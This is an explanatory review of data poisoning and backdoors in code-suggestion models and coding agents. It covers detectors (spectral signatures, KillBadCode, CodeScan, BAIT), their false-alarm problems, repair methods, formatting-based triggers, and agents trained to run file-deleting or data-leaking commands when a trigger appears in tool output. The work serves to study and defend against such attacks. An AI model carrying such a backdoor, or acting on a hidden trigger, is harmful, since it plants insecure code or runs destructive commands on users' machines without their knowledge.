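Activation clustering is based on the idea that a model can produce the same output for different reasons. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains that the model relies on a program's meaning for clean examples and on the trigger for poisoned ones, so the two should activate different parts of the network. The defender records the last layer's activity for every file and compresses it to a few numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the files into two groups, and the defender treats one as poisoned.

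Spectral signatures look for files that lie far from the average in the same direction. If hᵢ is the vector for file i and h̄ is the average vector, the defender finds the direction v in which the files vary most and gives each file the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

Each file's score is the square of its distance from the average along the direction v, so a file four units away scores 16. The defender removes the files with the highest scores. One direction is often not enough for code, so *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) combined several and reported finding almost all the planted examples.

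The results were much worse on code suggestion. Schuster and colleagues tested both methods on their two autocompleters and gave the defender some of the attacker's own planted files, which a real defender would not have. Yan and colleagues tested both on CodeBreaker with 20 planted and 20 clean examples. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied models that write code from a description. The table includes Improta's best result for spectral signatures with 5% of the data planted. The share of clean files flagged in that result is calculated from the published scores.

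| Test | Task | Method | Planted files found | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Completing code | Activation clustering | 73% to 100% | 34% to 88% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Completing code | Spectral signatures | 39% to 100% | 18% to 90% |
| Yan and colleagues | Completing code | Activation clustering | 85% | 85% |
| Yan and colleagues | Completing code | Spectral signatures | 70% | 80% |
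| Improta | Writing code from descriptions | Spectral signatures | 28% | About 9% |

A detector that flags the same share of planted and clean files is no better than chance, and some results were worse. When Schuster and colleagues used spectral signatures against the ECB attack on GPT-2, the method flagged 80% of the planted files and 83.2% of the clean ones, so discarding every flagged file would have increased the poisoning rate.

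Improta's experiment used an attack from *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), which replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. Improta calls the attack triggerless because the attacker adds no special text, and the ordinary description acts as the trigger context. The training set had about 1,200 examples, and the planted share rose in steps from 0% to 20%. Improta scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of planted examples that are flagged with the share of flagged examples that are planted, and is 1 for a perfect detector. At 20%, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, while the static analyser Semgrep reached 0.70. On entirely clean data, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of examples, depending on the model and settings.

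These models and their dataset were small, but larger ones face the same basic difficulty. The original form of spectral signatures compares only examples that share a label, such as "defective". Code suggestion has no such labels, so web servers, games and recipe programs all fall into one group. The natural differences between them may be larger than any caused by a few planted lines.

Changing the settings of spectral signatures can make them more effective. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 versions against nine attacks on code summarisation, where a model describes a function in words. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. Against five of them, the best version lowered the success rate further than the usual settings did, once from 100% to 4.29%. When 1% of the data was poisoned, versions that used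 ten or more directions reduced the average success rate to 10.8%, while those that used fewer left it at 97.8%. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions worked slightly better. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't tell which version to use.

A filter can also remove most poisoned files and still fail to stop an attack. Le and colleagues ran a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters. After filtering for one attack, fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining files were poisoned, yet the attack succeeded every time.

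### Measuring how unusual the code looks

Programmers repeat themselves a lot, so even a simple language model can often guess the next token in their code. A trigger an attacker inserts may be harder to predict. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a detector, KillBadCode, on this idea.

The detector starts with a small model trained on about 2,000 clean pieces of code. The model predicts each token from the three before it. KillBadCode then goes through the suspect data, deletes one token at a time and measures whether the rest of the file becomes easier to predict. If e(s) is the model's average loss on file s, deleting token t gives an improvement of

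δ(t, s) = e(s) − e(s without t).

Many harmless tokens give an improvement in some file, so the detector adds up each token's improvements across all files. It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every file that contains any of them.

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on finding defects, recognising duplicate code, searching for code and repairing faulty code, the only one of these tasks that requires a model to generate code. They used five kinds of trigger and poisoned 1% of the training examples. KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 tests. It also wrongly flagged an average of about 6.8% of clean examples, based on the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 8.3%. On code repair, it wrongly flagged an average of 2% of clean examples, and filtering reduced the attack's success rate from about 100% to 3.8%.

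More powerful language models were worse at this. In one test on defect detection, the simple model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean examples, while the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama flagged 92.87%. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model can use the rest of the file to make sense of an odd token, so deleting the token changes little. CodeLlama also took more than 21 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the simple model.

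KillBadCode may not work against the attacks on code suggestion, because it looks for strange triggers, but SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker can all use ordinary programming situations as triggers. Sun and colleagues argue that common words make poor triggers because they appear with too many different outcomes. That argument is weaker for code suggestion, where the planted examples compete only with other files that handle the same task.

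KillBadCode might instead detect an unusual payload, such as a heavily disguised one from CodeBreaker, but nobody seems to have tested this. TrojanPuzzle would be harder to catch because its strange text differs from file to file, so no single token would build up a high total. Sun and colleagues also say KillBadCode is unsuitable for triggers in comments. Similarly, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) left another detector out of its tests because that detector looks for triggers in working code, and the study had hidden them in docstrings.

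### Why most alarms are false

Because planted files are rare, most of a detector's alarms are likely to be false. If π is the poisoning rate, r is the share of planted files that a detector finds and f is the share of clean files that it wrongly flags, the share of its alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the earlier set of 80,000 files with 160 planted, a detector that catches 95% of planted files (r) and flags 5% of clean ones (f) would raise 152 correct alarms and 3,992 false ones, so only 3.7% of its alarms would be right. For at least half to be right, it would have to flag no more than 0.19% of clean files. No detector in the tests on code suggestion came close to that rate.

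Detectors therefore look better in experiments that use a lot of poison. In Improta's tests, Semgrep found 58% of the planted examples when they made up 5% of the data and 62% when they made up 20%. The share of its alarms that were correct rose much more, from 30% to 80%, mostly because there were more planted examples to find. If Semgrep made errors at the same rates as in the 5% test, it would flag about 93 of the 160 planted files in the larger set along with 5,600 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

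KillBadCode's published results also need to be adjusted for the share of examples that are poisoned. For one attack on defect detection, Sun and colleagues report that 96% of the detector's alarms were correct and that it flagged 3.81% of clean examples. Both figures can be true only if about half of the tested examples were poisoned. If 1% were poisoned, about 21% of alarms would be correct, and if 0.2% were poisoned, about 5% would be.

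Running a second detector on the 4,144 flagged files can improve these odds. If it had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 144 planted files and 200 clean ones, few enough for a person to read. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since clean code unusual enough to trigger one detector is likely to trigger another.

### When to discard every flagged file

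A developer could discard all 4,144 flagged files without checking which ones are poisoned. This would remove about 5% of the data and leave eight planted files. An attacker who wanted 160 files to remain would have to plant about 3,200, or 4% of the set, which would be much easier to notice.

Losing that much data may do little harm. When Le and colleagues discarded 10% or 15% of their training data, the average quality score of the model's descriptions changed by less than one point from about 18 out of 100. Developers also discard files for other reasons, as when *Seed-Coder* removed roughly the lowest-quality tenth of its data after earlier steps had reduced the volume by about 98%. But neither example shows that eight planted files would be harmless.

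Discarding every flagged file is a poor choice when the detector flags a third or more of the clean data, as activation clustering did in every test by Schuster and colleagues. It can also backfire when the false alarms fall mainly on code that resembles the payload. Suppose 1,000 clean files and 160 planted ones perform the task the attacker is targeting, and a filter removes 90% of those clean files but only 60% of the planted ones. That leaves 100 clean files and 64 planted ones, so the planted share of files for that task rises from 14% to 39%. The filter might still have removed only about 1% of the clean files in the whole set, so its overall false-alarm rate would look excellent. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for security-sensitive tasks.

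### Asking a language model to read every file

Current language models recognise most of the disguises that worked in 2024, so a developer could ask one to review the whole dataset, including comments. The files that Aghakhani and colleagues collected average about 9,600 characters, so 80,000 of them contain roughly 190 million tokens at four characters per token. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens read, one pass would cost about $190. *Seed-Coder*'s filtered data contains about a trillion tokens, so reading it once would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of the model's answers.

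Developers reduce this cost by having a large model label a sample of files and training a small model to imitate it. For *Seed-Coder*, the large model DeepSeek-V2-Chat scored 222,066 files for quality, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to score the rest. Tu and colleagues had a language model label 50,000 files in each programming language, then trained small classifiers on the labels.

Both projects' filters might remove some poisoned files, although neither was designed to. *Seed-Coder*'s criteria marked down large blocks of commented-out code. Tu and colleagues excluded files that contain only comments from their more selective dataset, and COVERT's planted files seem to fit that description. SIMPLE's files would probably pass a quality filter, because they are real programs with a few lines changed.

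Small models trained this way would have trouble learning to detect poisoned files. If 160 planted files were hidden among the 3.98 billion that Tu and colleagues kept after removing duplicates, a random sample of 50,000 would almost certainly contain none. The developer would have to add examples of known attacks, and the small model might then miss new ones. A cheaper model could instead select suspicious files for a stronger one to read, but the stronger model could not catch any poisoned file that the cheaper one failed to select.

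A strong reviewer should catch SIMPLE's payloads and most of CodeBreaker's. It might also catch COVERT's if the developer told it to treat code in docstrings as executable. TrojanPuzzle is harder to catch because each file contains only part of the payload, and the pattern becomes clear only when the reviewer compares several files.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a current model wrongly flags ordinary files across a large code dataset, or how often it notices payloads in docstrings. To find out, researchers could add poisoned files from each attack to a realistic dataset, let the model remove whatever it flags, and train a new model on the rest. Training the new model is necessary because the share of poisoned files removed is a poor predictor of whether an attack still works. In experiments by Le and colleagues, the correlation between that share and the defence's success was only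 0.31.

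## Can a poisoned model be recognised or repaired after training?

Many developers use a model that someone else trained and never see its training data, so they can only check the finished model. Developers who cleaned the data themselves also have reason to check the model, because a few poisoned files they missed can be enough to create a backdoor.

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues presented at the ACM security conference CCS in November 2026, tries to recover the payload from the model's output. It only has to send prompts and read the output, so it also works on a model hosted by another company.

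### Why the scanner doesn't need the trigger

If the payload consists of tokens a₁ to aₘ, the probability that the model writes it after a prompt x is

p(a₁ | x) × p(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

The trigger matters most for the probability of the payload's first token. The payload's tokens repeatedly appear in the same order during training, so once the first is present, the model tends to write the rest with or without the trigger.

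Suppose that a poisoned model, given no trigger, begins the payload in one suggestion out of 1,000 and then finishes it 80% of the time. A tester who reads ordinary suggestions would find the full payload in about one of every 1,250, but would find it in about 80% of outputs by typing the payload's first token and letting the model continue.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a scanner for general language models on this principle. They proved that, under certain assumptions about training, the later payload tokens keep a high average probability after the first one if the scanner averages over enough ordinary prompts. The scanner doesn't know the first token, but it can try every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that takes 32,000 attempts, whereas there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token payloads.

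The same search works when the trigger is an ordinary programming situation and there is no added text to find.

### How CodeScan finds a payload

To use CodeScan, the defender first names a weakness and supplies 20 clean prompts for it, each a real file cut off just before a security decision where a clean model would normally write secure code. CodeScan appends a candidate token to each prompt and lets the model continue for up to 60 tokens. The candidate tokens can come from another model's vocabulary. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on three poisoned models with three vocabularies each, and it detected the poisoning in all nine combinations.

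CodeScan then compares the 20 outputs line by line. It parses each line into an AST, replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, and groups lines with the same tree. For example, `eggs = boil(4)` and `lunch = boil(12)` would fall into the same group.

To judge how far the outputs agree, CodeScan uses the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i. Entropy is 0 if all the outputs have the same structure. With K groups, it reaches its maximum of log₂ K when the groups are equally large.

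If 20 outputs fall into groups of 16, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. These contribute about 0.26, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.22 to the entropy, for a total of 1.02. If the groups are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the two shares of 0.2 contribute about 0.46 each and the four shares of 0.15 about 0.41 each, for a total of 2.57. Both totals are calculated from the unrounded terms.

| Group sizes | Entropy | Highest possible | Share of the highest | Structures kept |
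|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 1, 1 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 51% | The largest |
| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 73% | The two largest |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.57 | 2.58 | 99% | None |

CodeScan accepts a single structure as dominant if its group has more than five outputs and is at least twice as large as the next. The group of 16 easily meets both conditions. If no group meets them, CodeScan checks the entropy and stops if the value exceeds 85% of the maximum, as it does for the six groups of similar size. In the middle row, two structures are common and the rest are rare, so CodeScan follows both.

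The method repeats the comparison on the next line, using only the outputs in the surviving groups. When the outputs diverge, it keeps the lines they had in common. It then restores the details that placeholders had replaced, choosing the most common version of each. These details matter because a single argument can determine whether code is secure. In the certificate attack, for example, some outputs had the payload's structure but lacked the argument that turned the check off.

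Finally, CodeScan uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the recovered code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan flags the code model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token.

The exact thresholds made little difference when Yan and colleagues varied them one at a time. Output length mattered more, because many outputs of only 20 tokens ended before the payload was complete.

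### Why BAIT is misled by ordinary code

BAIT looks for repeated tokens instead of repeated structures. For each candidate token, it follows the model's most probable continuations across 20 prompts and calculates a Q-score, the average probability of each token in the recovered sequence given the tokens before it. A score above 0.9 counts as evidence of a backdoor. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities, which not every provider reveals.

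The method works well on text. Across 153 general language models, Shen and colleagues reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that the scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests that included three closed OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service.

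Code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose. If BAIT appends the word `month` to 20 unfinished programs, a clean model may continue nearly all of them with a list of months starting with January. Every token in that list is highly predictable, so BAIT gives it a high Q-score and wrongly reports a backdoor.

BAIT can also miss a real payload, because the model adapts the payload to each program. One output may open a file called `index.html` and another `order.html`, with the same structure but different variable names. The varying names lower the token probabilities, so BAIT may stop before recovering the whole payload. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the payload from only 36 of 84 poisoned models, while CodeScan recovered it from 82.

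Evidence from text models supports this explanation, because BAIT also has trouble finding payloads with no fixed wording there. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it missed a backdoor that made a chat model answer harmful requests, probably because the answers varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT raised no false alarms on clean general language models but missed backdoors triggered by input length.

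### The test on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They also poisoned six larger models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. The attacks were SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, each with an added trigger and with an ordinary trigger context. The payloads were the web-page, certificate and network flaws the same team used in 2024.

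To separate the contributions of CodeScan's two steps, they also tested a language model that reviewed all the outputs without grouping them, and a version of BAIT that used the language model to confirm its findings. The table covers the 111 smaller models.

| Method | F1, web page | F1, certificate | F1, network | Clean models flagged | Average time per poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
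| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7.4% | 58 minutes |
| Language model without grouping | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.1% | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 70.4% | 4 hours 32 minutes |
| BAIT with language model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0% | 5 hours 19 minutes |

The F1 scores here have an unusual meaning because Yan and colleagues calculated them only on the poisoned models. They counted a detection as correct only if human experts agreed that the recovered code contained the planted flaw. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models but recovered the wrong code for three of them. It also identified all six larger models.

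Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the language model, since a version without the grouping step did almost as well as the full scanner. However, that version and BAIT had an advantage. When either reached the six-hour limit, the researchers also tested the payload's true first token, which they did not do for CodeScan. Grouping mainly saves time and money by discarding most candidates before they reach the language model. In one comparison on the certificate flaw, the language model's fees averaged $2.68 per scan without grouping and about $0.02 with it.

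CodeScan's false-alarm rate is much less certain than its detection rate. It wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 24%. The six-hour limit may also have hidden some false alarms, because the researchers counted a model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing by then, even if it had not tried every token.

The scan also checked each clean model for only one weakness. A defender checking for many would be more likely to get a false alarm. If every check wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models and the errors were independent, 15 checks would flag about 68% of clean models at least once. The errors probably overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but a person would still need to review the recovered code before rejecting a model.

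Planted files made up 1% to 5% of the training files, far more than the 0.2% in the original studies of COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. In a separate test of SIMPLE on the web-page flaw, the researchers lowered the rate to about 0.2%. CodeScan recovered the payload even at rates where the attack seldom worked, which suggests that an attacker can't avoid detection simply by planting fewer files. However, the researchers gave CodeScan the payload's first token in this test, so it did not measure whether a full scan would have succeeded.

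### What CodeScan can miss

Two of the three wrong recoveries came from TrojanPuzzle models. Yan and colleagues had given these models an added trigger containing a word that the model copies into the payload. CodeScan's clean prompts don't include the trigger, so the models left a gap where the word belonged, which made the code invalid. CodeScan still flagged both models, so a developer deciding whether to use them would have been correctly warned, although the recovered payload was incomplete.

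Four other TrojanPuzzle models with the same kind of trigger wrote the complete payload without it. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models filled the gap using what they had learned about valid code in general. CodeScan also made no incomplete recoveries when the missing word came from an ordinary import statement, probably because the clean prompts contain the same import. Taking the word from an import is the more realistic form of the attack, so TrojanPuzzle's dependence on the prompt may cause CodeScan little trouble in practice.

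A more serious problem arises if the language model that checks the recovered code can't detect the payload. GPT-5 mini detected most of the disguised samples in the researchers' own benchmark, but they also planted a payload that GPT-5 had rewritten to evade its own detection. They judged that GPT-5 mini couldn't detect this payload either, so they gave CodeScan the correct first token and inspected the results by hand. They found the insecure code in the model's outputs.

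This test shows that the grouping step can still isolate a heavily disguised payload, but not that CodeScan would have flagged the model by itself. GPT-5 mini might have recognised the payload in a normal scan, where CodeScan names the target weakness. If automatic checking fails, a person could read the structures that survive grouping. In the cost comparison, CodeScan sent GPT-5 mini an average of 201 structures for the certificate flaw before it found the payload, so reading them by hand would be tedious but possible.

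An attacker could also plant several versions of the same payload. When Yan and colleagues mixed three versions in one model, CodeScan found two. The third rarely appeared in the model's suggestions, even with the trigger present, so mixing versions also weakened the attack. Finding one version is enough to reject the model, but a developer who removed only the versions CodeScan found would leave some of the poison behind.

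CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to name the weakness in advance. The scanner uses that choice to select the prompts and to query the language model, so it can't discover a kind of flaw the defender didn't list. It also wouldn't flag secure but unwanted behaviour, such as a preference for one company's libraries. Yan and colleagues reply that security audits normally focus on a limited number of serious, well-understood flaws, and that attackers tend to choose these too. They extended the scanner to path traversal and unsafe data loading without changing the method, and it detected all six models they had poisoned with those flaws.

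### Looking for the trigger instead

A defender who has the model's files can look for a backdoor without specifying which weakness it introduces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on models memorising their poisoned examples. The scanner gives a chat model the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate the text that follows under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples this way, including the trigger.

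The scanner collects fragments that recur in this output and tests each one as a possible trigger. When a real trigger is present, the model's attention heads tend to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output changes and usually becomes more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

These signs were clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence and weaker when it produced insecure code, because the code still depended on the rest of the prompt. Both tests used an added phrase as the trigger, but attacks on code suggestion can use ordinary web code instead, which leaves no odd phrase to recover. A plain code-completion model also has no user turn for the method to start from. The method therefore complements CodeScan on chat models but probably can't replace it for code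 completion.

### Repairing a model by pruning it

CodeScan doesn't remove the backdoors it finds. A developer who has the training data can search it for the payload CodeScan recovered, delete any planted files the search finds, and train the model again. A developer without the data has to discard the model or try to repair it.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested a repair method called fine-pruning, which earlier researchers had developed for image recognition. It is based on the assumption that a backdoor depends partly on neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. The defender runs clean files through the model, records how active each neuron is and removes the least active ones until the model's accuracy starts to drop. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model on the clean files.

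They applied this to the 350-million-parameter CodeGen models they had poisoned with the path-traversal payload. Each model had 81,920 neurons of the relevant kind. Accuracy first dropped noticeably after they removed 4% of these, and dropped again at 8%. They fine-tuned both versions on 10,000 clean files, then repeated the 4% repair with ten poisoned files among the 10,000. The table shows attack@10 for the models with 4% removed.

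| Stage | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 80% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Clean files, three epochs | 70% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Clean files, ten epochs | 55% | 52.5% | 25% |
| Ten poisoned files included, three epochs | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Ten poisoned files included, ten epochs | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |

Even with entirely clean files, the repaired models suggested the payload for a quarter to a half of the prompts. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results after ten epochs. The repair also reduced the models' coding ability. Their average pass@50 on HumanEval fell by 1.25 percentage points, or about two problems out of 164, and the score of the model poisoned by TrojanPuzzle fell by 3.38 points.

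It is unclear whether the pruning contributed anything. In the researchers' longer training run, which had no defence, attack@10 after ten epochs on the poisoned data was somewhat lower than after the repair for all three attacks. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because each epoch of the longer run used eight times as many files. A fair test would apply the same clean fine-tuning to an unpruned model, but the paper reports no such run.

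Fine-pruning may also work poorly against this kind of attack. An image backdoor might respond to a small sticker that never appears in clean photographs, so the neurons that detect it could stay inactive on clean data. Here, the trigger is ordinary code that handles a file request, and the payload is a real library function. The neurons involved probably have other uses, so they would be active on clean files too.

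Ten poisoned files among the 10,000 used for repair cancelled the benefit of the first three epochs. After ten epochs, SIMPLE's success rate was 10 points higher than with clean files and COVERT's was 15 points higher, while TrojanPuzzle's was the same. A random 10,000 files from the original training set, where 160 of 80,000 were planted, would contain about 20 poisoned files, twice as many as in this test. The repair files therefore have to come from a source the developer can trust, and they must also cover the full range of code that the model should be able to write.

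### Backdoor-like weaknesses in models nobody poisoned

A backdoor-like response doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such responses in six normally trained code models. Their tests covered finding defects, searching for code, summarising code and repairing it. For each task, they used optimisation to search for variable or function names that would push the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

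They found such names in all four tasks, but how well the names worked varied widely. On defect detection, they changed the answers of the model UniXcoder 68% of the time on average, but those of CodeT5 only 6%. The effect was weaker when the model had to write text or code. When StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder summarised code, the average success rates were 5.4% and 7.1%. In one example, renaming a variable made StarCoder describe a function that closed something as one that opened it.

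The main cause appears to be accidental patterns in the training data. If a word happens to occur mostly in code with a certain label, the model can use it as a shortcut. Chen and colleagues measured this with a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the share of a word's occurrences that come with the target label, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share across all words. They treated a score above 3 as a sign of bias. In the code-search and summarisation tests they examined, every misleading name contained at least one biased word. Removing it weakened the effect much more than removing another part of the name. Changing training settings such as the learning rate made little difference. The misleading names also carried over between models, most strongly between models fine-tuned on the same data.

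Calling all of these weaknesses natural slightly overstates the case, because some of the names the search produced are long strings of unrelated words that programmers are unlikely to choose. Chen and colleagues checked that most of the individual words occur in real code, but a model may respond only to the full combination. The results are better evidence that an attacker could find and use these names than of how often programmers would use them by accident.

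In the same models, planted triggers for defect detection worked nearly every time, and the files containing them formed separate clusters in the models' deeper layers. Files with the accidental triggers stayed mixed in with the others. If a trigger works this reliably and the files containing it cluster separately, that is some evidence of poisoning.

In code suggestion, a modest success rate can't rule out an attack, because planted payloads often have a much weaker effect there. Chen and colleagues did not test whether normally trained models suggest insecure code when completing a program, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common that is.

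Clean models sometimes write insecure code, as CodeGen did before it was fine-tuned on poisoned files. A positive result from CodeScan therefore shows, at most, that the model strongly tends to write a certain piece of insecure code. This tendency could come from planted files or from a mistake that many programmers make.

Whether a flaw was planted by an attacker or learned from honest developers' code matters less for deciding whether to use the model than for deciding how to fix it, since both kinds of flaw can harm users. Deleting an attacker's files won't help if the same pattern appears in thousands of files from honest developers, because retraining on those files would probably reproduce the flaw.

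Chen and colleagues reduced the accidental weaknesses through a form of unlearning, training the model on examples that paired the misleading names with the correct answers. The average attack success rate fell to 3.0% on defect detection, 3.5% on summarisation and 1.7% on code repair, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Other defences, including activation clustering and KillBadCode, gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the weaknesses worse.

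Unlearning can only remove associations that the defender has already found. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a second search method, ScanNBT, which found a more varied set of misleading names in the same model. For code suggestion, a developer could try a similar repair by pairing the trigger context with secure code once CodeScan had recovered the payload, but neither team tested this.

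To find out where a payload came from, a developer could also run CodeScan on the model from before fine-tuning. If that version already writes the same insecure code, the fine-tuning data didn't introduce it. If only the fine-tuned version does, the developer still has to examine the fine-tuning files to tell an attack from a common mistake.

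## Do the findings hold for today's models and training pipelines?

The original tests of COVERT and TrojanPuzzle used CodeGen models with 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which only continued Python files. A coding agent in 2026 is usually a much larger model that reads a whole project, edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Its developers train it in several stages, and predicting public code is only the first. For the older results to apply, the planted code must get past the developers' filters, a larger model must still learn from it, and its effect must survive the later stages of training.

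### Larger models still learn planted behaviour

To test CodeScan, Yan and colleagues poisoned models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and nearly all of them learned the payload. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model. But planted files made up a much larger share of the training data for these models than for the CodeGen models, so the results don't show how small a share would be enough to poison a larger model.

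In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 70 billion parameters and a trigger that consists only of the code's layout. Many teams use a formatter, a program that makes line breaks and spacing consistent. A poisoned model could suggest secure code to a team that uses one layout and insecure code to a team that uses another, even if their existing code is otherwise identical.

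The trigger comes from the programmer's own formatter, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the prompt. Tran and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks that need an inserted phrase, but the 2024 version of TrojanPuzzle already used ordinary web code as its trigger context.

The bigger difference is that the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a helpful coding tool, rather than planting files in somebody else's training data. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary code in several formats, then on a dataset in which about half of the examples pair the chosen format with insecure code and the rest pair unformatted code with secure code.

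Tran and colleagues tested a poisoned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on real scripts with one function removed. The table shows how often the completed script contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Test scripts | Poisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, without trigger | Original model, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 618 | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Path traversal | 441 | 64.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
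| Command injection | 220 | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 251 | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| SQL injection | 170 | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

The model made only one suggestion per script, so these rates are closer to attack@1 than to the attack@10 figures for COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. They also include any code with the flaw, not just one exact payload.

Model size made little difference. On a separate set of test programs written by a language model, the average rate of insecure code with the trigger was 86.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 87.4% for the 32-billion one and 87.9% for the 70-billion Llama 3.3. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the lowest average, 64.5%. These averages are calculated from the published results. Tran and colleagues write that Llama resisted the attack better than DeepSeek because of its safety training, but their table shows that Llama wrote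 insecure code more often for all five flaws.

The poisoning had side effects that a careful user could notice. In 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the trigger made the 32-billion-parameter model introduce a cross-site scripting flaw 83.2% of the time. Many of those scripts probably had nothing to do with web pages, so some of the suggestions should have looked out of place. The five poisoned versions of the model also scored on average 6.0 points lower than the original on HumanEval and 7.6 points lower on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. A user could detect this loss by comparing the model's scores with those of the original, which is public.

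### The formatting attack doesn't hide its payload from CodeQL

*Poison with Style* hides the trigger but not the payload. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to decide whether a suggestion was insecure, so CodeQL flagged every suggestion they counted as a success. A programmer who ran the same checks on the completed file would have received a warning each time. By contrast, CodeQL missed most of CodeBreaker's payloads.

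The paper nevertheless describes the attack as robust to static analysis, based on a test with Meta's scanner CodeShield. CodeShield caught 74.1% of the command-injection flaws in code from the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model, but none of the input-validation, path-traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. Nobody had disguised this code, so CodeShield probably missed those three types of flaw because it had no suitable rules for them. It also caught almost the same share of command-injection flaws without the trigger (73.8%), which suggests that the result depends on the scanner's rules and not on the attack.

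Reformatting the programmer's code before it reaches the model may not stop the attack. When Tran and colleagues changed up to five of the formatter's settings, the attack's success rate for input validation fell only from about 97% to 91%, and an attacker could prevent that drop by training the model on such variations. Switching to a completely different format might work better, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could choose the format that sets off the backdoor.

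A more useful test would be to give the model the same program in several formats and compare its suggestions. On the real scripts, the original 32-billion-parameter model's rate of insecure code changed by less than two percentage points between formatted and unformatted prompts, so a large change would be suspicious.

### Coding agents can learn to run harmful commands

An agent can do harm without writing insecure code, because it can run a harmful command itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, which is known as remote code execution.

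Three of the post's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory demonstration of such an attack. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on records of an agent solving programming tasks. In the planted records, the agent came across a trigger in a tool's output and then ran a command that deleted files, leaked data or gave an outsider access. As in the formatting attack, the attacker controls the training and publishes the finished model.

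The researchers then had the agents work on five open-source projects that weren't in the training data. With the larger of two amounts of poison, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials, depending on the model and the command. Without the trigger, the agents never ran the command in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, command and amount of poison, and ran it in 5% of trials in the other combination.

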